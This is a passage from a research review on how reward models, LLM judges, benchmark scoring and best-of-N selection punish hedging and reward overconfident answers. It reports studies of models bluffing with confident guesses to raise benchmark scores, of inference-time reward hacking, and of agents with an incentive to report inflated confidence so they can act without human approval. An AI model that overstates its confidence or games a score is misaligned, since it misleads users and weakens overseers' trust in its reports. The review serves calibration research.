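The other is that a reward model can use hedging as a proxy for wrongness when it can't judge correctness itself. The hypothetical rater from earlier ignored tone and preferred right answers, but still chose confident answers over hedged ones 60.5% of the time because the hedged answers were more often wrong. A reward model that can detect hedges but can't tell which answers are right would fit those choices best by deducting about 0.43 points for hedging. It would then apply that deduction to right answers as well, and so learn a bias against hedges that the rater doesn't have.

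Both explanations are hypotheses. The closest test is by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness rather than confidence. On rewritten pairs, these features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models had learned preferences that the people in the study didn't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this to modest imbalances in the training data, which the reward models may have exaggerated.

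Their list-formatting result shows that raw counts from training data can understate a preference. In the sample of training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. On rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people who judged those pairs favoured lists about as often. This suggests that the reward models had not amplified the human preference, and that other differences between the training answers had hidden its strength. The same could be true of hedges, in which case reward models would be copying a dislike that the raw counts understate.

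An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train several reward models on the same answers, varying only how often the hedged version wins, and then measure how much each model deducts for hedging on matched pairs. If a model still deducted for hedging after training on data in which hedged and plain versions won equally often, the cause would have to be something other than the raters' dislike of hedges. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

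## Do LLM judges and benchmark scoring rules penalise uncertainty?

Unlike a reward model, which only turns an answer into a number, an LLM judge takes instructions, so a developer can tell it to ignore tone and check only the facts. The developer can also give it the correct answer to check against. With both, hedging should not affect the judge's score.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test this. In one part, the judge receives a factual question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and labels the chatbot's answer correct or incorrect. The 2,000 chatbot answers come from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In the other part, the judge receives an instruction with one right and one wrong response, and has to pick the right one. This part has 823 pairs, and each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

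The researchers took the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners that Zhou and colleagues found most often in model output. They had GPT-4o insert these phrases into the answers without changing the meaning, using each about as often as models do. They checked the results by hand and edited 2% to 4% of them. Each answer therefore had a plain, a strengthened and a hedged version.

This is how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers as correct:

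| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

All five judges accepted fewer right answers when the answers contained hedges, even though the judges were given the reference answer. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but this didn't offset the loss because 844 of these 1,000 answers were right. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. On right answers, hedges flipped 19.8% of its verdicts, while strengtheners flipped only 2.7%. The figures for the small Llama model were 47.4% and 5.1%. The effect was weaker on Bing's right answers,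 where hedges flipped 9.0% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

(The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that preferred answers with markers. Its own breakdown by question set shows the usual dislike of hedges, so its summary table probably has that judge's right and wrong answers swapped. The row above uses the corrected order.)

The paper also concludes that more capable judges are more robust. That's hard to reconcile with this table, where GPT-4o lost 19 points on right answers and the 70B Llama model lost three.

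Some of the hedges are strong enough to complicate the result. About a fifth of the insertions were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know", and an answer containing one of these may not clearly commit to anything. But when nine human annotators, three for each version, graded 100 answers with the reference in view, they were almost as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain and strengthened ones (87.3%). They agreed with each other somewhat less about the hedged answers.

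This is consistent with the evidence that raters sometimes mark down answers that express doubt. Those raters had to judge how good an answer was, usually without knowing the truth, while the annotators only had to check whether an answer matched a reference.

### Choosing between two answers

In the paired test, the judge had no reference answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which it picked the right response:

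| Judge | Both plain | Only the right one hedged | Only the right one strengthened | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

The order of preference matches the one Zhou and colleagues found in their reward model, with plain answers first, strengthened ones second and hedged ones last. But GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo lost only five to seven points when the right response was hedged, whereas the reward models that Fein and colleagues audited lost about 23 on average. The questions differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a judge that can tell which response is wrong will mostly give that more weight than tone.

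The last column matters for selection. When both responses had a hedge, accuracy stayed close to where it started or rose a little, but it fell when only one did.

Hedges also affect the judge's choice more when the responses are close in quality. In another experiment, the 70B Llama model compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where either, both or neither could be right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. That drop of about 36 points is more than twice the same judge's drop on pairs with one right and one wrong response.

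The researchers tried warning the judges that such markers "may be deceiving" and, separately, asking them to reason before giving a verdict. Each change made the judges more robust but did not remove the bias.

### Have newer judges improved?

All of EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and there is little later evidence. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models fill in score sheets for job-interview answers. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20% lower than the 3.276 for confident ones, and every model scored hedged answers lower. Three methods narrowed the gap on average, but some models remained biased or became more so.

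Tone is hard to separate from substance in a job interview, because an employer may want a confident candidate. A judge that rewards confidence there isn't necessarily making the mistake GPT-4o made when it was given a reference answer. The study still shows that the bias extends to graded scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts and paired choices.

However, language models don't penalise every sign of uncertainty. The three LLM judges mentioned earlier favoured answers that recommended "embracing uncertainty", but this is weak evidence of how they would score an answer that hedges.

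It is unclear whether the bias has shrunk. The two strongest judges did best in EMBER's paired test, which gives some reason to expect progress, but GPT-4o's results on single answers give a reason to doubt it. The interview study can't settle the question because it used a different task. Running EMBER unchanged on the judges of late 2026 would be inexpensive and would answer the question directly.

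### Zero points for "I don't know"

Even a judge that isn't biased towards confident answers can discourage honesty if the scoring rule doesn't let it reward admissions of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks have this flaw. They compare language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

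Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A model that guesses dates at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on 1,000 such questions it would earn about 2.7 points and state about 997 falsehoods. A model that always said it didn't know would state no falsehoods but earn no points, so a leaderboard would rank it lower.

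Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

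Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that appear on prominent leaderboards or have their own. Nine give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model has to repair real software, and an honest "I couldn't find the fault" scores the same as a failed repair.

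The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge with a ten-point rubric. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Read literally, the rubric ranks "I don't know" below a partly invented answer, but judges may not score abstentions that way in practice.

Some benchmarks take uncertainty into account. In the Bias Benchmark for QA, many questions can't be answered from the information given, and "unknown" is the correct option. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error next to accuracy, and in 2025 most models had an error above 70%. But accuracy is its main measure, and a model can raise its accuracy by guessing, regardless of its calibration error.

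### Making wrong answers cost something

The classic repair is to subtract points for errors. If an error costs $L$ points and abstaining earns 0, then answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen level of confidence $t$, one therefore sets the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, which would actually set the bar at 67%. The 2026 version has the right number.)

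The model from the first section shows the effect. It was right on all five answers it gave at 90% confidence and on two of the other five, which it gave at 40%.

| Penalty for an error | Bar for answering | Points for answering all ten | Points for abstaining on the doubtful five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | −2 | 5 |

Several entrance exams in India use or have used penalties like these, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to guess. If the penalty is hidden, the choice of scoring rule determines whether models that guess more score higher, and developers will argue about which rule is fair. They also propose changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination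 test is easy to ignore.

SimpleQA illustrates that last problem. It distinguishes abstentions from errors, but people often quote its accuracy alone, which its creators did not intend. A few developers report better measures. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" in an Anthropic system card, which adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. They think even this is too blunt, because it favours answering whenever confidence is above 50%, a threshold too low for stating a lift's weight limit and too high for guessing at an acronym.

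### What happens when models know the penalty

The 2026 paper tests how the choice of score affects a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The questions at this stage didn't mention any penalty.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Net score without the check | Net score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
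| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the net score for all four models, so whether a developer would adopt it depends on which measure they look at. The size of the fall in accuracy is more informative than the fall itself, which was almost guaranteed because the check can only turn answers into abstentions. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, while its error rate (accuracy minus net score) fell from 28% to 9%.

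Stating the scoring rule changed the results even without the check. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included an explanation of how abstentions and errors would count, with the threshold at 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to guess because errors carried no penalty. Claude's caution had therefore lowered its score under ordinary grading by about nine percentage points.

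But the models didn't adjust enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a more striking failure in six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They told the models that a right answer to a multiple-choice science question would earn nothing and a wrong one would lose a point. Refusing was never worse than answering, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a bare gamble on the same terms, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could weigh the odds but mostly didn't when they also had a question to solve.

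It helped to use separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence, and deciding whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is perfect. Always refusing would still have scored slightly higher. A benchmark that states its penalties therefore also tests whether a model can use its confidence to decide when to answer, and a model could estimate its confidence accurately and still fail. Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a single model that learned to follow stated confidence thresholds.

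### Objections to the argument

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause models to bluff. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, faults standard training and evaluation for rewarding guesses. Training with right-or-wrong rewards would encourage guessing directly. A leaderboard affects models only when people use it to choose which data, methods and models to keep. Kalai and colleagues say developers do optimise for scores this way, which is plausible, but their experiment compares scores and doesn't track developers' decisions. They also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Most leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining during that time, so developers must have had other reasons to reduce errors.

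Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a more practical objection, which is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer, yet keep giving confident guesses when it doesn't. A test without stated penalties is closer to normal use, and it could also measure whether a model can identify which mistakes would be serious without being told.

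The main problem for hedges is that these scoring rules have categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Under plain accuracy, "I think it was 1648, but I'm not sure" earns full marks if 1648 is right, so the rule neither punishes nor rewards the hedge. But if the grader is a language model that grades the way GPT-4o does, the hedge can only lose points, and a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to remove it.

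An error penalty doesn't change that. If the grader counts the sentence as an answer, the model receives the full penalty for a wrong date, however clearly it warned the reader. A model that is 60% sure, when the threshold for answering is 75%, should then say "I don't know" and withhold the date. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed the same drawback of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and that benchmarks should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess".

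## When is it right to mark down a hedged answer?

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Suppose a scorer who knows nothing about the subject sees one hedged and one unhedged answer from this data, exactly one of which is right. The unhedged answer will be right about 72% of the time, so the scorer should choose it.

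### How much a hedge reveals

The five models in that study were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They answered 78 general questions, mostly trivia, and 64 on medicine, law and popular misconceptions. Nobody asked the models how sure they were, so the hedges are the ones an ordinary user would see, though an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged some hedging.

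Most wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Even when a question lacked a key name and the model had to guess whom it was about, only 27.3% of the wrong answers had a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete questions. That difference could be due to chance.

As noted earlier, the wording points to the right one of a random right and a random wrong answer about 56% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes it as standard in research on people's confidence. A perfect signal scores 1. Ties count as half, and most pairs in this data are ties:

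- only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs
- only the right answer has one in about 8%
- the two are alike in the other 70%

That gives 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 because they used three levels of certainty instead of two.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) offers another measure, which divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

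$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

These hedges are a real sign of error, but they remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong.

A scorer should also give a hedge less weight the more it already knows. Hedges were 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), so by Bayes' rule a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by 2.2:

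| Chance of error before considering the hedge | Chance of error after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% |

The bottom row describes a judge with a reliable reference answer. A hedge gives that judge no new information, so GPT-4o made a plain mistake when it rejected correct answers because of their hedges. The other rows may overstate the effect, because they treat the hedge as new information. If a scorer can already tell that a question is hard, the hedge probably adds less.

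### Hard questions and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each. It names the capital of France correctly 95 times and never hedges. It names the capital of Palau correctly, as Ngerulmud, 40 times and gives the larger city of Koror the other 60 times. It puts "I'm not sure, but I think" in front of half the correct answers about Palau and half the wrong ones.

| Question | Plain and right | Plain and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong |
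|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of Palau | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Across both questions, 60% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 23% of the plain ones. That difference could help someone decide which questions to leave to the model. But avoiding hedges doesn't help a scorer choose among the Palau answers, because the plain answers about Palau are also wrong 60% of the time. The answer it picked would be just as likely to be wrong, and the reader would lose the warning.

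The plain answers about Palau have a worse average Brier score than the hedged ones, 0.49 compared with 0.24 (lower is better), if readers take a plain answer as 90% confidence and a hedged one as 40%.

"It's Ngerulmud" and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Ngerulmud" give the same answer, so they are equally accurate. A scorer with access to the correct answer could still prefer the plain version when it is right, because its Brier score is 0.01 against 0.36 for the hedged version (lower is better). But when the answer is wrong, the plain version scores 0.81 and the hedged version 0.16. To follow the Brier score, the scorer would have to reward the hedge on wrong answers more than it penalises it on right ones. The reward models that Fein and colleagues audited mostly penalised the hedge in both cases.

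The Palau example assumes that right and wrong answers to the same question are equally likely to be hedged. Real models may hedge wrong answers slightly more often, or their uncertainty may mostly reflect how hard the question is.

There is good evidence that uncertainty follows difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave competition maths problems to eight models and measured a problem's difficulty by the share of the other models that got it wrong. They also put each problem to a model in seven different forms and counted how often its answers disagreed. Disagreement had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with difficulty. The correlation was still 0.49 when they kept only the problems that the model had solved in its original form. A model can therefore be unsteady on a problem that it gets right, and a hedge on a right answer isn't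 necessarily a false alarm. (Bao and colleagues measured behaviour here, not wording.)

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested whether a model's confidence can also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They drew 30 answers per question from nine open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks, then paired right answers with wrong ones for each question. Confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was higher for the right answer 56.1% of the time. When the model could only rate an answer 0 or 1, the figure was 52.2%.

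That 0-or-1 rating was the best calibrated of the four signals they compared, with an error of 0.005 after rescaling. Calibration across questions is therefore little help in choosing among answers to one question. The best signal for choosing was the probability the model gave to "1" when it rated its own answer, and it picked the right answer only 62.3% of the time.

Sadi and colleagues' data suggest that hedges reflect more than how difficult a question is. After they allowed for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high on wrong answers as on right ones, compared with about 2.6 in the raw counts. This comparison is rough because regressions of this kind tend to give larger ratios than raw counts do. But each model answered each version of a question only once, so the result applies more to choosing between different models' answers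 than to choosing among several answers from one model.

A small penalty for hedging can be reasonable when two answers to the same question disagree and the scorer can't tell which is right, but accuracy doesn't justify one when the answers agree.

### What well-placed hedges do for readers

In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong. In the version with calibrated wording, every right answer was worded confidently and every wrong one was hedged. Players made the correct choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds. By the later rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

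In the version that began with some overconfident errors, players were only 76% accurate in the early rounds. They also began to trust hedges slightly more, relying on 9% of hedged answers, although every hedged answer in that version was wrong.

The 97% is close to an upper limit. No real model hedges on all its errors and nothing else, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

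Real hedges help much less than perfect ones would, but they do help. If someone played the same game with the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, relying on every answer would earn an average of 0.11 points per question. Looking up the hedged answers and relying on the rest would earn 0.16, and perfect hedges would earn 0.56. A scorer that removed the hedges would eliminate the gain from 0.11 to 0.16.

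The puzzle study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, shows that the benefit of hedging depends on which moves are hedged. When the researchers hedged only the AI worker's wrong moves, people's acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of right moves barely changed.

The researchers also tried hedging whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold. This produced 29 hedges on wrong moves and 13 on right ones:

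| Move | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The hedges discouraged people from right moves more than from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test the drop on right moves for significance, and it is based on only 13 moves, so its exact size is uncertain.

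These hedges fell on errors 69% of the time, only slightly more often than hedges placed at random would have, since the worker was wrong on about 64% of the moves in the study. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, meaning it was no better than chance at separating wrong moves from right ones, so this part of the study in effect tested hedges that carried no information.

### Hedging on everything

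If a model hedges on every answer, readers can't tell which ones to check, and they may start to ignore hedges. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used to express how certain it was in Japanese were hedges, a much larger share than in English. Bilingual people who saw openings in both languages were more willing to rely on a hedged opening in Japanese than in English. This fits with people discounting hedges they see often, but Japanese speakers hedge more in general, so the model's habits may not be the cause.

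Too much hedging also does immediate harm. In one version of the trivia game, five of the right answers in the first 20 rounds were hedged. Players' accuracy in those rounds was 66%, ten points lower than in the version with five overconfident errors. This drop didn't last, unlike the damage from false confidence.

One experiment suggests that even uninformative hedges can help readers, which complicates the case for penalising them. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested 404 people, most of whom saw answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. The engine was right on half of the eight questions. For some participants, a random half of its answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". These people agreed with the engine less often and gave more correct answers of their own than people who saw no hedges. Further analysis suggests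 that they did better because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

(The puzzle study cites this experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues do report one.)

The random hedges probably helped because people trusted an unreliable search engine too much and could check its answers elsewhere. In the puzzle study, people had no other source to check. If the search engine had been right 95% of the time, most random hedges would have led people to check correct answers. A general warning that the engine was often wrong might have worked as well, though Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

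Consistent underconfidence is a smaller problem than uniform hedging, because people can learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone, with feedback after every round. When the AI consistently understated its confidence, people's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten. When it overstated its confidence, accuracy rose from 55% to 87%.

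Learning worked because confidence still differed sharply between right and wrong answers. If every answer sounds equally doubtful or equally sure, there is no pattern to learn. In ordinary use, people also rarely find out right away whether an answer was right. So when answers are scored, preserving the difference in tone between a model's stronger and weaker answers matters more than preserving its average tone.

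### What a scorer needs to know

A scorer should mark down hedges that a model adds no matter how confident it is, but not hedges that match the chance of error. To tell them apart, the scorer needs information that isn't in the answer.

To judge whether a hedge should be marked down, a scorer needs to know, among other things, how confident the model is in the claim. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) estimated this confidence by repeated sampling and scored how well the wording matched it. When they asked five models to hedge exactly where the models were uncertain, the match was weak. The models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and sounded sure of others that kept changing. A scorer would have been right to penalise some of the hedges on consistent answers.

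But a score for this match alone can reward the wrong behaviour. The 2024 study averages its score equally over all levels of confidence from 0 to 1, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. The best result for any model was 0.70. A model that gave every answer the same middling hedge, worth 0.5 on the scale of decisiveness, would be off by 0.25 on average. It would score 0.75, higher than every model in the study, even though its hedging would not help readers. To catch this, a scorer has to check across many answers that the hedging varies with confidence.

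A scorer also needs to know what a phrase means when a given model uses it on a given task. Liu and Cohan found that for most of their 13 models, the confidence behind a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Possibly" could therefore reflect more confidence on an easy set of questions than on a hard one. The confidence behind different phrases also differed little. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind different phrases on the same dataset varied by only about 16% of its mean, so a scorer can't infer a precise probability from the choice of words.

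A model's stated confidence can be informative on one subject and useless on another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* describes a model whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. A scorer that learned to rely on this model's stated confidence on the applied questions would do no better than chance if it used it to identify correct answers to the science questions.

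Finally, a model can make the same mistake in every sample, so the scorer needs known answers to some similar questions to check whether the model's confidence is accurate. Most human raters and reward models have none of this. They are given a question and one or two answers, with no way to distinguish an "I'm not sure" on an answer that has a 40% chance of being right from one on an answer that has a 95% chance.

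## Does choosing the best of several answers make output more overconfident than the model?

Best-of-N selection could remove most hedges from a system's output without changing the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets a question right half the time and hedges in 80% of its answers, right or wrong. The system draws N answers, and the scorer always prefers an unhedged answer to a hedged one. A reader then sees a hedge only if all N answers contain one. The probability of this is $0.8^N$, which is 41% at N = 4 and 3% at N = 16.

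Accuracy stays at 50%, because in this example an answer's tone is unrelated to whether it is right. If readers read a plain answer as 90% confident and a hedged one as 50% confident, average confidence rises from 58% for a single answer to 74% at N = 4 and 89% at N = 16. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grows from 8 percentage points to 39.

The damage is smaller if the plain answers are more accurate. Suppose they are right 70% of the time and the hedged ones 45%, so that overall accuracy is still 50%. At N = 16, the selected answers are then right 69% of the time, and overconfidence is about 20 points. If the scorer could always recognise a right answer, it could return one 94% of the time at N = 4, so losing the hedges would do little harm.

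### A milder preference

Real scorers don't reject every hedge. They also react to detail, length, clarity and much else, and as far as hedging is concerned, all of that is noise. Suppose each answer's score is a fixed amount for its tone plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Pairwise choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the scorer prefers plain answers by odds of $w$ to 1, and $k$ of the N answers are hedged, a hedged answer wins with probability

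$$\frac{k}{k + w(N-k)}$$

As N grows, the hedged share of the pool settles at 80%, and the odds of a hedged winner fall from 4:1 towards 4:$w$. They can't fall any further. A 60:40 preference means $w = 1.5$ and a 95:5 preference means $w = 19$, which gives these chances that the reader sees a hedge:

| Preference for plain answers | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 80% | 75% | 73% | 73% |
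| 95:5 | 80% | 47% | 23% | 17% |
| Always | 80% | 41% | 3% | 0% |

With a mild preference for plain answers, then, choosing the best of a thousand answers makes output hardly more overconfident than choosing the best of four. But this limit depends on how the noise in the scores is distributed. The winner of a large draw usually has a lot of noise in its favor, and a hedged answer needs slightly more than a plain one to reach the same score. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, each extra point of noise is rarer than the last by the same factor, so the hedged answer's disadvantage is the same however high the winning score is.

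Normally distributed noise has a thinner tail, where each extra point is harder to get than the one before. As N grows, the winning score rises, and the same handicap does more to reduce a hedged answer's chance of winning. With a 60:40 preference, the hedged share keeps falling, but slowly, to about 64% at N = 64, 56% at a thousand and 42% at a million.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about the quality of the selected answer in *Whether or Where?*. They treat a reward model's score as true quality plus noise. With normal noise, quality reaches the best possible level when N is large enough. With Laplace noise, whose tail falls off like the Gumbel's, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, it eventually drops back to the average, because the top scores are almost entirely due to noise. By the same reasoning, heavy-tailed noise would eventually cancel a penalty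 on hedging and bring the hedged share back to 80%.

Their analysis also covers noise that is larger for some answers than for others. If the noise is normally distributed, selection eventually favours the answers with the widest spread of scores as N grows, even if their average score is lower. If hedged answers vary more in their scores than plain ones, a very large N could favour hedging, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether selection favours hedged or plain answers.

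### When the score is also the stated confidence

Selection can create overconfidence even if the scorer neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. This happens when the score used to pick an answer also serves as the confidence in it. Some systems use a verifier, a model that estimates the chance that an answer is right, and treat its estimate for the winning answer as the system's confidence.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N selection to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. (Their paper also discusses "hedging", but they mean limiting how hard a system pursues a high score.)

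Suppose every answer to a question has a 50% chance of being right, and the verifier's estimates of that chance average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of N estimates will average about 60% at N = 4, 68% at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64, because choosing the highest favors overestimates. The winning answer is still right only half the time.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested a verifier on answers generated by various models. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidate answers in all 126 runs.

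*Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection can make a confidence threshold fail to keep errors among accepted answers below a target. When a system set the threshold using unselected answers but applied it to best-of-N winners, errors rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target for one verifier. For a second verifier, which relied on the model's own confidence, they rose from 0.78 to 1.12 times the target. The verifiers accepted no answers in most trials, and these figures exclude those trials.

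Most verifiers judge each answer in isolation, which may be part of the problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) tested a verifier that judges all the candidates together. That verifier was better calibrated on the answers it chose than ordinary verifiers were on theirs.

These results are about numerical confidence. They apply to hedges only if the system words its answer to match the verifier's estimate.

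### An experiment with up to 32 answers

The most detailed controlled test is in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers AI agents that may act without human approval if they report high enough confidence. Such an agent has a reason to report high confidence whether or not it is justified.

The study tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 tasks: 40 arithmetic problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks, with easy and hard ones in each group. The model produced 16,000 answers, in five batches of 32 per task. The researchers measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They had first tried asking the model for its confidence, but it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

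For each task, a selection rule picked the answer with the highest value of

$$-(r - y)^2 + b \cdot [\,r \ge r_{\min}\,]$$

where $r$ is the answer's confidence and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The second is a bonus of size $b$ for confidence at or above a threshold. Lovén and colleagues combined six values of N from 1 to 32, six bonus sizes from 0 to 4, three thresholds and five batches, which makes 540 configurations. All of these drew on the same 16,000 answers, so they are not 540 independent experiments.

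Without the bonus, choosing among 32 answers cut the Brier score by 50.3% compared with a single answer. With the largest bonus, the Brier score for choosing among 32 answers was 41.2% higher than without the bonus.

For example, two wrong answers with 60% and 72% confidence have Brier penalties of 0.36 and 0.52, so the rule without a bonus picks the less confident one. With a bonus of 1 for reaching 70% confidence, their values become −0.36 and +0.48, so the rule picks the more confident one. It would also pick that wrong answer over a right answer with 65% confidence, which has a value of −0.12.

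The selected answers did cluster just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below 70%, 65.8% of the answers selected with a bonus had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% of single, unselected answers. When Lovén and colleagues chose among the answers at random instead, the share was 19.2%, and neither the benefit of selection nor the harm from the bonus appeared.

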